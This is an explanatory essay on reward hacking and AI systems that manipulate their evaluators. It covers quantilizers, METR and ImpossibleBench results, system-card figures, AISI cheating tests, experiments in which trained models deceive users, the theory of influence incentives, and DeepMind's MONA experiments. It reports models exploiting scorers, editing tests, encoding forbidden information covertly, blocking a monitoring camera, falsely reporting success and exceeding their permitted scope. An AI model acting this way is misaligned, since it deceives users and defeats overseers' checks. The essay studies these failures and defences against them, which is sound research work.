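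He also distinguished doing what feels like a good idea from pursuing the good feeling itself. People generally do the first, which is close to a tautology, while a hedonist does the second. Turner answered that he did not object to the first. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grade to choose a plan, without making a high grade his goal.

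### Does the distinction hold up?

Whether an assistant uses such plans depends partly on what it wants. Suppose two assistants have the same approval model, and both discover that it gives top marks to any plan containing a certain odd phrase. The first wants the highest score, so it adds the phrase. The second wants the user to be well served and treats the score as an estimate of that, so it ignores the score for such plans. Loosemore's two machines differ in the same way, since a protest changed the plan only if the machine's goal referred to the programmers' intentions.

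The second assistant is much less protected against mistakes it hasn't discovered. If it generates ten million random plans and takes the one that looks best, it will choose the manipulative plan as surely as the first assistant would, even though it doesn't want to fool anyone.

Turner replied that a sensible agent knows this about itself and doesn't search that way. He said he usually considers at most three plans himself. Shah answered that a short list isn't necessarily safe, because something had to generate the plans on it. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, pointed out that people plan this way and still invent cults and crazy ideologies. He argued that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to do about as much thinking as a society does, and might have as many dangerous ideas. Turner conceded that he had become somewhat more worried about this.

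Checking helps, but only up to a point. If the second assistant checks its plans and catches 99 of every 100 manipulative ones, the share of manipulative plans falls from one in a million to one in 100 million. The best of a million plans is then manipulative about 1% of the time instead of 63%, but the best of ten million is still manipulative nearly 10% of the time. Checking helps less with the first assistant, because it has a reason to aim its search at plans that get past the check.

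Turner argues that slightly wrong values do less damage than errors in a grader. He says that someone fanatical about pink diamonds and someone fanatical about white ones would both make diamonds, while an AI that wants high evaluations of its diamond-making would make none.

Turner seems right about pink and white, but the difference in his example is harmless. An assistant that likes formal letters slightly more than its user does will write slightly stuffy letters. If it values her contentment instead of her welfare, it will see nothing wrong with sedating her, however carefully it checks its reasoning. The drip stories describe this second kind of error, and Turner's distinction doesn't protect against it.

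The second assistant would also have to come from training, which usually involves a grader. The model that learned to write "Solution" could learn this without aiming for high grades. So Turner gives a good reason not to build a system whose final aim is a high score, but a weaker reason to think that the alternative avoids the problem.

### Choosing less hard

Another approach is to keep the flawed score but limit how hard the system selects for high scores. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to do this that comes with a guarantee. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the situation, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1%.

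If the slice is a fraction q of the base distribution, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected harm from using a top-1% quantilizer is therefore at most 100 times the expected harm from sampling the base distribution. For the assistant, a top-1% quantilizer raises a one-in-a-million risk of choosing the manipulative plan to at most one in 10,000, whereas taking the best of a million plans raised it to 63%.

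One attraction of the guarantee is that it doesn't depend on knowing which plans are bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. But much of the safety comes from selecting less strongly. An assistant that drew 100 random plans and took the best would also have about a one in 10,000 risk of choosing a bad plan.

The same limit applies to brilliant plans. If only one plan in a million contains the idea the user needs, the top-1% quantilizer will find it about once in 10,000 attempts. Narrowing the slice makes the brilliant plan and the manipulative one more likely by the same factor. Whether a quantilizer is worth having therefore depends on how good ordinary plans already are.

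MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that small risks add up over many choices. In the example, an assistant that makes 10,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-10,000 risk of picking a manipulative plan, has a 63% chance of picking at least one.

The base distribution matters just as much. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. People manipulate each other, and if one in 1,000 plans in the base distribution were manipulative, the guarantee would allow a risk of 10%. It's also unclear how to build a quantilizer out of a modern neural network. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

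### Fooling the model and changing the person

The assistant could get a high score for a letter in three bad ways. It could fill the letter with phrases that the approval model overrates, include an impressive claim that the user won't notice is false, or sedate her.

The overrated phrases raise the model's predicted rating but don't deceive the user, who reads the letter, dislikes it and says so. Her rating contradicts the prediction, and engineers can add it to the training data.

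The falsehood fools the user. She approves, as the model predicted, so the error doesn't show up in her ratings. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball instead of actually grasping it. They say their experiments don't capture this problem, in which the labels fail to match what people want. Still, the falsehood hasn't changed the user, and she will object if someone tells her about it.

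Describing the plan to the user fully and honestly, both before and after the assistant carries it out, can show whether the plan fools her or changes her. She rejects the phrases and the falsehood both times, but she rejects the sedation only beforehand, because once sedated she is content with anything. A different answer afterwards doesn't by itself prove tampering, since people also revise their informed opinions for good reasons, such as having tried something.

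Turner describes a case in between, in which a planner might write a plan that impairs the people who read it, so that they give it an enormous score. The harm happens while they evaluate the plan, so even an honest description beforehand would be unsafe.

A better approval model no longer overrates the phrases, but it may still favor sedation, depending on which concept of approval it learned. If it predicts how she will rate things afterwards, it can give sedation a high score and be right about her rating. We can learn little about this case from the overoptimization experiments, because nothing the language model wrote could change the gold model.

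## Do trained systems act against intentions they can state?

Bostrom's machine knows that nobody wants its plan and carries it out anyway. Since 2025, several groups have looked for the same behavior in language models, mostly with programming tasks. Automatic tests usually score the code, so a model can sometimes get full marks without writing a working program. Researchers can then read the code to see how.

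### Asking the model afterwards

The best-known example comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests new AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast version of a small program for graphics chips. A scoring program would time o3's version and compare its output with a correct answer. o3 wrote code that took the correct answer from the running scoring program and returned it. The code also switched off a mechanism that the timer relied on, so o3's version seemed to run almost instantly.

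METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploit was what the user wanted, so it doesn't give the same answer about every exploit.

METR calls such behaviour reward hacking: getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the set-up instead of solving the problem. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, and METR suspects that this made cheating easier and perhaps gave o3 the idea.

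METR also tried telling o3 more clearly what it wanted. It ran one RE-Bench task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 95% when METR asked o3 to use only methods that the designer probably intended. It was 70% when METR asked o3 not to reward hack, and also 70% when METR told it that Stanford researchers would use the work against Alzheimer's disease. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reprints these results.

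Each prompt was run only 20 times, so the difference between 70% and 80% is two runs and could easily be luck. We also can't conclude that asking for the intended method made things worse. But none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour. METR acknowledges that the Alzheimer's story was contrived enough that o3 may not have believed it.

People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial reason to score highly, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. They had easier ways to cheat, though, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

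### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

METR had to judge which solutions were cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided most of that difficulty by making honest success impossible. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, a correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The prompt told the model to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that passed must have disobeyed these instructions. The prompt stated the user's intention, so there was no need to ask the model about it.

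GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that involved repairing real multi-file software when the tests had been altered to contradict the instructions, and 54% when the tests also contradicted themselves. In one case, a test required the same value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrote a type of object that equals any string. Other models wrote code that counted the tests' calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call.

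These are clear violations, but another example is less damning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was given a test containing a false claim about how Python copies classes. It corrected the test by reversing the claim and added a comment explaining why. This was disobedience, because the prompt forbade editing tests, but a user who wanted working software might well have been grateful. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating on the self-contradictory tasks by editing tests, and some of those edits may also have been repairs. Their scores are therefore a better measure of disobedience than of indifference to the user's goals.

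GPT-5 and o3 also cheated much less when they had an acceptable way to give up. The prompt told models to stop if the tests were wrong, but the standard set-up kept making them try again. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the self-contradictory software repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

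### Newer models and stricter instructions

Developers now run similar tests themselves and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates on impossible tasks with and without an instruction not to hack. The table lists these rates alongside the earlier results.

| Source | Model and task | Looser wording or none | Stricter wording |
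|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3, research task | 80% | 70% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, short coding puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | o3, short coding puzzles | Over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, software repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, software repairs | 55% | 50% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
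| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The tasks differ too much for us to rank the models by these figures. The rates also don't estimate behavior in ordinary work, because every task except METR's is impossible to complete honestly. But we can compare the last two columns within a row. Stating the intention more plainly nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short puzzles but made only a modest difference on long repairs. For Opus 4.6 using a computer, the rate was higher with the instruction than without it.

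METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. METR also estimated the length of tasks Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considered neither figure robust. It warned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats.

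Britain's AI Security Institute asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string, under rules about what they could attack and how. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five sometimes broke the rules. Mythos Preview did so least often, in 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

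When AISI asked the models about their actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, and AISI thinks some of them may have genuinely misunderstood. So most of these cases are not clear examples of a model acting against an intention it could state. o3's ten "no" answers, a year earlier, were a clearer example than most of them.

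After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authorisation in real incidents in 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without the safeguards used in its public version, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in these simulations.

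This is the best evidence so far of a model following an intention where its predecessor didn't, though it comes from the developer. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. It also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. Before Astra's release, METR had warned that a sharp fall in visible misconduct might mean that models had learned to evade detection.

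That warning needs care, because we could use it to dismiss any good result. OpenAI's scope test counts actions, so a model couldn't reach 0% just by not stating its reasoning. It would have to recognise that it was being tested and behave better as a result. A low rate on an unfamiliar task that looks like ordinary work would be harder to dismiss.

### Misreading, inattention, habit or motive

A model that cheats may have misunderstood the request. This explains GPT-5's results on the short puzzles well. The loosest prompt told it to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so it had to guess which mattered more. METR suggested that a model might also think a task is a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, particularly in cybersecurity, where the task is to break into things. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why a model would cheat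 after saying that its plan isn't what the user wanted. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5 wrote an object that compares equal to everything after the prompt had told it not to contort the code to pass the tests.

A model might also know what the user wants without using that knowledge when it acts, just as a person who knows that a guest is vegetarian might still serve her chicken soup. METR asked o3 about the user's intention only after o3 had made its plan, and the question drew attention to the conflict between the two. The answer shows that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it had recognised it while planning.

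The reasoning that models write before acting offers some help here. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of the AISI cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87%. This is only weak evidence of inattention, because a model can consider something without writing it down. But AISI also saw models consider whether a step would count as cheating and then take it. METR read the reasoning behind a sample of o3's suspected hacks and found that o3 had worked through the exploit in much the same way as it described it in its output. That rules out an accident, although o3 could plan an exploit without noticing that the user would object.

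If inattention were the only cause of the cheating, a reminder in the prompt should stop it. A reminder nearly halved Mythos Preview's cheating rate on coding tasks, so inattention may account for a good part of that model's cheating. For o3, stricter wording cut cheating on the short puzzles from over 85% to 33% but made little difference on METR's research task. A more direct experiment would ask the model, before it acted, whether its plan matched the user's wishes, then let it continue. If the model said no and went ahead anyway, inattention would no longer be a plausible explanation.

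Models may also cheat from habit, because cheating earned high rewards in training. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks, so the behaviour presumably came from earlier training on similar ones. On a programming-contest task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from a place that didn't contain them. This also suggests habit, because a system that was carefully working out how to get the best score would probably have checked first. AISI likewise thinks that the differences between models are due more to how developers trained them than to their general ability.

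If faulty rewards create the habit, better rewards should weaken it. Anthropic found in September 2026 that a pattern of biased reasoning had become less common in its successive models. It tentatively credits changes to its training environments.

Rogero summarises a November 2025 Anthropic study of the company's production training. Models that learned to exploit their tests also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Telling the models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable did more to prevent the wider misconduct.

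This result is hard to explain if training only teaches a model to exploit tests. The exploit could earn the same reward with or without permission, yet the model learned different things from it. It seems that a model that cheats against its instructions learns something general about breaking rules, while one that cheats with permission is still doing as it was told. If so, understanding the intention did affect what the model became, and made things worse when the model cheated against its instructions. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why the method works, and that later research has found gaps in it.

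Finally, a model may know what the user intends and give it little weight, as Bostrom's machine does. The most relevant experiment is a July 2026 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. As Rogero describes it, the researchers trained o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each preferred, then examined what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. This is better evidence about motivation than METR's question, because the researchers controlled what the model had learned about each party's preferences before it acted. But they tested only one model, which was already unusually prone to reward hacking.

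Habit and motive are compatible explanations, since a habit of exploiting tests could develop into a general preference for whatever the grader rewards. In a new situation with no answer files, an assistant that only has a habit of looking for them is harmless, but one that generally seeks the grader's approval has a reason to look for new ways to get it, including ways that work on a human grader.

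### From gaming a test to working on a person

Cheating on a coding test doesn't alter anyone's mind, so it doesn't show that a model would drug someone. METR expects similar behaviour wherever training rewards a score, including attempts to convince a judge that an answer is good. But exploiting a test often takes only a few lines of code and raises the score at once. Sedating a user would take a long plan with many chances to stop, and training data contains far more about why that is wrong than about how test files should be treated.

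Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a case closer to that of a human judge. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that mostly behaved well beforehand, to win approval from users played by other language models. In one setting, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence, but only some would reward the model for giving it. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage them. It gave everyone else appropriate advice, so it evidently still knew what good advice was. In its written reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful replies as being for the user's own good, even when this required misreading the conversation. The researchers called this motivated reasoning, but they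 warn that it may not reflect how the model reaches its decisions. The result still differs from that of o3, which answered "no" ten times, because a model that has convinced itself it is helping can't so easily tell us that it isn't.

The obvious weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which models trained on feedback from real people learned to convince them that wrong answers were right. Later evidence from ordinary use is mostly about false reports of success. According to Rogero, in August 2026 the research group Transluce examined transcripts of people working with coding assistants and found that the assistants often overstated what they had achieved or weakened checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

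Most of this behaviour deceives people rather than changing them. In another of Williams's settings, the assistant learned to tell users it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. A user who found out would object as strongly as before the lie. When a second model filtered the worst replies out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which comes slightly closer to changing what they want. In the drug-use setting, the model validated wishes its users already had.

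The closest case to the drip involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking. The simulation gave them a pleasant experience if they went ahead, and they then rated the assistant more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead. It raised its score by changing what the person did and how she felt when she gave her rating. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, so the experiment shows that training can find such a strategy when it raises ratings, but not how often it would raise them with real people.

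## When does changing the evaluator pay, and does a shorter horizon prevent it?

The assistant in the smoking experiment gained nothing from hiding the risks until the user had taken up smoking and enjoyed it. This kind of influence may lower the assistant's ratings at first, and any gain comes later, when the changed person rates it. Engineers can't easily alter how people change, but they can choose the optimisation horizon, which is how many future steps of reward count when they train an action or when the system chooses one. If the later ratings don't count, the assistant shouldn't benefit from changing the user.

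### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that a person's preferences never change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, each step has a state of the world, s, and a cognitive state of the person, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change both. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it turns s into s′, so someone whose θ has changed may rate the same action differently.

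In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step; otherwise, he goes back to his natural state.

| | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The ratings for doing nothing come from an example in the paper's appendix. It has the same mathematics but a more wholesome story, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise.

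Under real-time scoring, the AI's total is the sum of R_θ over all H steps, where θ is the preferences Bob has at each step. He starts in his natural state, so he rates the first act of influence at −100 and later ones at +100.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

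In each row, every plan that switches between the two actions does worse than the better plan listed. With a horizon of one or two steps, the AI scores highest by leaving Bob alone. With three or more, it scores highest by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, which he would have hated before the change.

Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive by comparison with an AI that always does nothing. The incentive exists if every policy with the highest expected score changes how likely Bob's cognitive state is to follow each possible course. In symbols, P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | do nothing) for every optimal policy π*. By this definition, the scoring rule creates an influence incentive over Bob at a horizon of three, but not at one or two.

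The comparison isn't always easy to make. A news feed has to show something, so in their example of one, Carroll and colleagues had to choose, somewhat arbitrarily, which content counted as doing nothing.

### A strong objection only postpones the influence

The result doesn't depend on Bob's extreme numbers. Suppose that once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates more theories at only +20. Influencing him then scores higher when −100 + 20(H − 1) is greater than 10H, which is true for horizons of 13 steps or longer. Or suppose he rates the first act at minus one million and later ones at +100. The AI would still do better by influencing him if its horizon were 11,113 steps or longer.

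Carroll and colleagues prove a general version. Their theorem covers settings with finitely many states and no chance events, in which the person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can get a higher average rating per step after influencing her than it could ever get without influencing her, then real-time scoring creates an influence incentive at sufficiently long horizons. The condition is:

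r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

Here r̄ is the average rating per step over an unlimited future, s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the influence, and ε is some positive number. The maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence her. The proof works because the AI takes the loss from influencing her once but gains the advantage at every later step, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who can go back to his natural state, but the arithmetic gives the same result for him.

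The theorem also gives distant steps as much weight as near ones, while engineers often give distant steps less. If each step counted 90% as much as the one before, Bob's later ratings could favor influence by at most 810 points. An initial rating below −800 would then deter the AI however long the horizon, but his actual rating of −100 would not.

Real-time scoring can even favour influence that the person rejects both before and after it happens. In another of the paper's examples, she initially rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she rates doing nothing at 25 and influence at 20. In either state she would rather the AI left her alone. But over two steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her once and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25. Influence scores higher because it raises all her ratings, much as a dopamine drip would.

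Even if the ratings are right, concluding that she is better off assumes that a point from her old self is worth the same as a point from her new self, which philosophers dispute. Bob couldn't solve the problem by exaggerating his first objection more as the horizon got longer, because the conspiracy theorist could inflate his ratings too. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no end.

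None of this shows how often influencing people would raise the total rating in practice. The ratings are invented, and nobody has measured how a real person's ratings would shift across such a change. But the theorem does show that people's strong objections at first are not enough to guarantee that a system adding up their ratings over a long future would leave them alone.

### Clickbait

Engineers could shorten the horizon if a long one causes the problem, and this works in Bob's case. But earlier researchers disagreed about whether a shorter horizon reduces or increases influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects.

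A short horizon limits the possible kinds of influence. If it takes 20 conversations to change someone's politics, a system that learns from five-conversation episodes can't carry out the whole plan during training. A short horizon can also leave too little time for the gains from influence to outweigh the losses, as in Bob's case with a two-step horizon.

The third effect goes the other way, because a short horizon can leave out the later drawbacks of influence. The standard example is clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader rates clickbait at 10 and a decent article at 8, and that once disillusioned she rates everything at 2. With a horizon of one, clickbait wins by 10 to 8. With a horizon of two, starting with clickbait totals 12, while starting with the article totals at least 16. A recommender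 that looks only one step ahead will therefore disillusion her, even though this lowers its own future ratings.

YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that this reduced clickbait. But they say a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to make people addicted, which takes many steps. They add that nobody knows whether today's recommenders have learned to do this.

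There also isn't always a single horizon beyond which influence yields more reward than doing nothing. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing yields a reward of 1 at each step. Influence yields −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Its total reward is lower than that of doing nothing at horizons of up to 5, higher from 6 to 15, and lower again from 16 onwards. An engineer who found no influence at horizons of 5 and 20 might wrongly conclude that every horizon in between was safe.

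### When one step contains a long future

An engineer may also think a system has a short horizon when it effectively has a long one. According to Carroll and colleagues, David Krueger and colleagues argued in a 2020 paper on hidden incentives that a short horizon may hide the value of influence from a system, but that the training set-up can accidentally reveal it.

In 2016, for example, YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the viewer's whole session to last. The length of a session also depends on the videos that come later, so a video that gets someone hooked is credited with everything she then watches. This happens even though the system looks like a one-step optimiser, because it makes one choice and predicts one number.

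Suppose the engineers keep retraining the predictor on sessions that its own recommendations produced. The new predictions reflect how the system now behaves later in the session, and the system uses them to choose videos. Carroll and colleagues prove that repeating this process converges on the same policy as ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning, provided the predictions become accurate enough. They warn that good predictions are hard to get and that viewers and videos keep changing, so it is unclear how far real recommenders move toward that policy.

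The same could happen to the assistant. If its engineers score each reply by how satisfied the user is at the end of the month, the assistant's real horizon is a month, even if it plans only one reply at a time.

### Paths from an action to a score

A causal influence diagram makes it easier to see which later events can affect a score. It has a node for each decision, event and part of the score, with arrows from causes to effects. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams to study control incentives. A system has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher if it were able to set that variable directly. In a diagram with a single decision, a control incentive over a variable is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the score.

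When the horizon is two or more, the AI's first action can affect its score by changing Bob's beliefs and, through them, his later ratings. Shortening the horizon to one stops the AI from affecting its score in this way, because the later ratings no longer count.

A system can have a control incentive without an influence incentive, and vice versa. At a horizon of two, the AI would score higher if it could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist after the first step without losing any score, so it has a control incentive over his beliefs. But it has no influence incentive, because influencing him would lose more score than it gains. With clickbait at a horizon of one, the recommender gains nothing from the reader's later disillusionment, so it has no control incentive over her trust, but it still destroys that trust as a side effect. Removing control incentives therefore protects people only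 from influence that benefits the system by raising its later scores.

### Foresight from the evaluator

A system that ignores the future entirely isn't much use. If the assistant cared only about the next rating, it might never do research before writing a letter, because the research brings no reward by itself. In 2014 Paul Christiano suggested avoiding this problem with approval-directed agents, which take whichever action an overseer would rate most highly. The overseer can approve of the research because she expects it to improve the letter, so the agent doesn't need to pursue later rewards itself.

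Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe and test. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action so as to maximise the sum of all rewards from then on:

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …

The subscripts number the steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. MONA trains it to maximise only two terms, both for the current step:

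r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

The first term, r_I, is the immediate reward. The second, r_A, is approval, the evaluator's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

In process-based feedback, evaluators rate each step of a piece of work instead of its result. An agent rated this way can still learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds the ratings together, so it has a reason to take a first step that makes later steps easier to score well on. MONA also rates each step, but it doesn't let later ratings reinforce earlier actions.

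Theorem 3.1 in the paper shows that when a MONA agent takes action a_i, it has a control incentive over the state that the action immediately produces and over the two rewards for that step, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has a control incentive over later states and rewards, up to the end of the task. The proof follows the arrows in the causal diagram. Later rewards aren't part of the MONA agent's objective, so no path through later events leads to that objective.

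The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from how MONA defines the objective. The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained network may still do other things. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. An agent could pick up long-term aims some other way, for instance from a "character" developers gave it, or could stumble into the first half of a harmful plan and then find the second half rewarding.

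### Easy tests, coded loans and a blocked camera

The experiments concern multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved score. In each experiment, an ordinary agent and a MONA agent received the same rewards, but rewards from later steps could reinforce earlier steps only in the ordinary agent.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. A language model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set of tests with the same right answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't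 written. The MONA agent earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

The MONA agent got no reward for writing thorough tests. Trivial tests carried no penalty at the first step under either method, but ordinary training let the agent gain reward from them at the second step, and MONA didn't. The pattern held across ten training runs with each method. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve it.

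In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewriting. The researchers made up the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched whether the applicant had money left over only 70% of the time.

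The ordinary agent learned to covertly signal applicants' nationality through its tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an otherwise identical English teacher had an "extremely low margin" that needed careful consideration. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the ordinary agent's accuracy fell sharply, which shows that it was using nationality. The MONA agent's accuracy didn't change, and it did about as well as anyone could without that information. Both agents almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalties.

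The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the ordinary agent still hid the nationality. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it learned.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to tampering with an evaluator. An agent on a small grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, but the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

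Most of the results appear only as graphs, but *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from DeepMind's released data for a version with a neural network. The ordinary agent ended training with a hacking rate of 91.5% and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent's rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

### What the forecast leaves out

The agent left the camera unblocked because of both its short horizon and the way the researchers set its approval term. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval term perfectly forecasts the highest future reward the agent could get, MONA finds the policy with the highest total reward. In Camera Dropbox, that policy blocks the camera. The researchers avoided this by basing the forecast on an agent that played honestly with one box, so blocking the camera earned no approval. When they added noise to the forecast,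 the one-step agent solved the task less reliably, but a slightly longer horizon could restore good performance without any hacking, even with a lot of noise.

They also tried basing approval on results. In the loan experiment, they gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and used the outcome of its decision as the approval score. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the approval score now included the outcome of the later step.

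Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether an action seems like a good idea to the evaluator, not on what happens afterwards. They describe a range of options. The safest is to approve an action only if it would help the evaluator finish the job herself, but this is very restrictive. They expect the best choice will often be for her to judge how useful the action is, knowing the AI will carry on from there but without watching it do so. At the other extreme, she waits for the final result and rewards every step accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

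One intermediate option is to ask a prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict that the agent will score well. The evaluator would then approve of the summary without knowing why.

An approval model that predicts the user's eventual ratings can go wrong in the same way. It would give high approval to ordering the sedative, and an assistant with a horizon of one would order it. MONA helps only if the approval model predicts what she would think of the plan.

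### What the agent loses

MONA gives up some ability in exchange for safety. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move that top players first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. An evaluator forecasting the move's value would probably have given it a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible for a MONA agent to learn. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

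In theory, the loss has a limit. If the approval term correctly forecasts how well an expert would do after each action, and training works perfectly, the MONA agent will score at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at each step it picks the best available action, rather than the one the expert would have picked.

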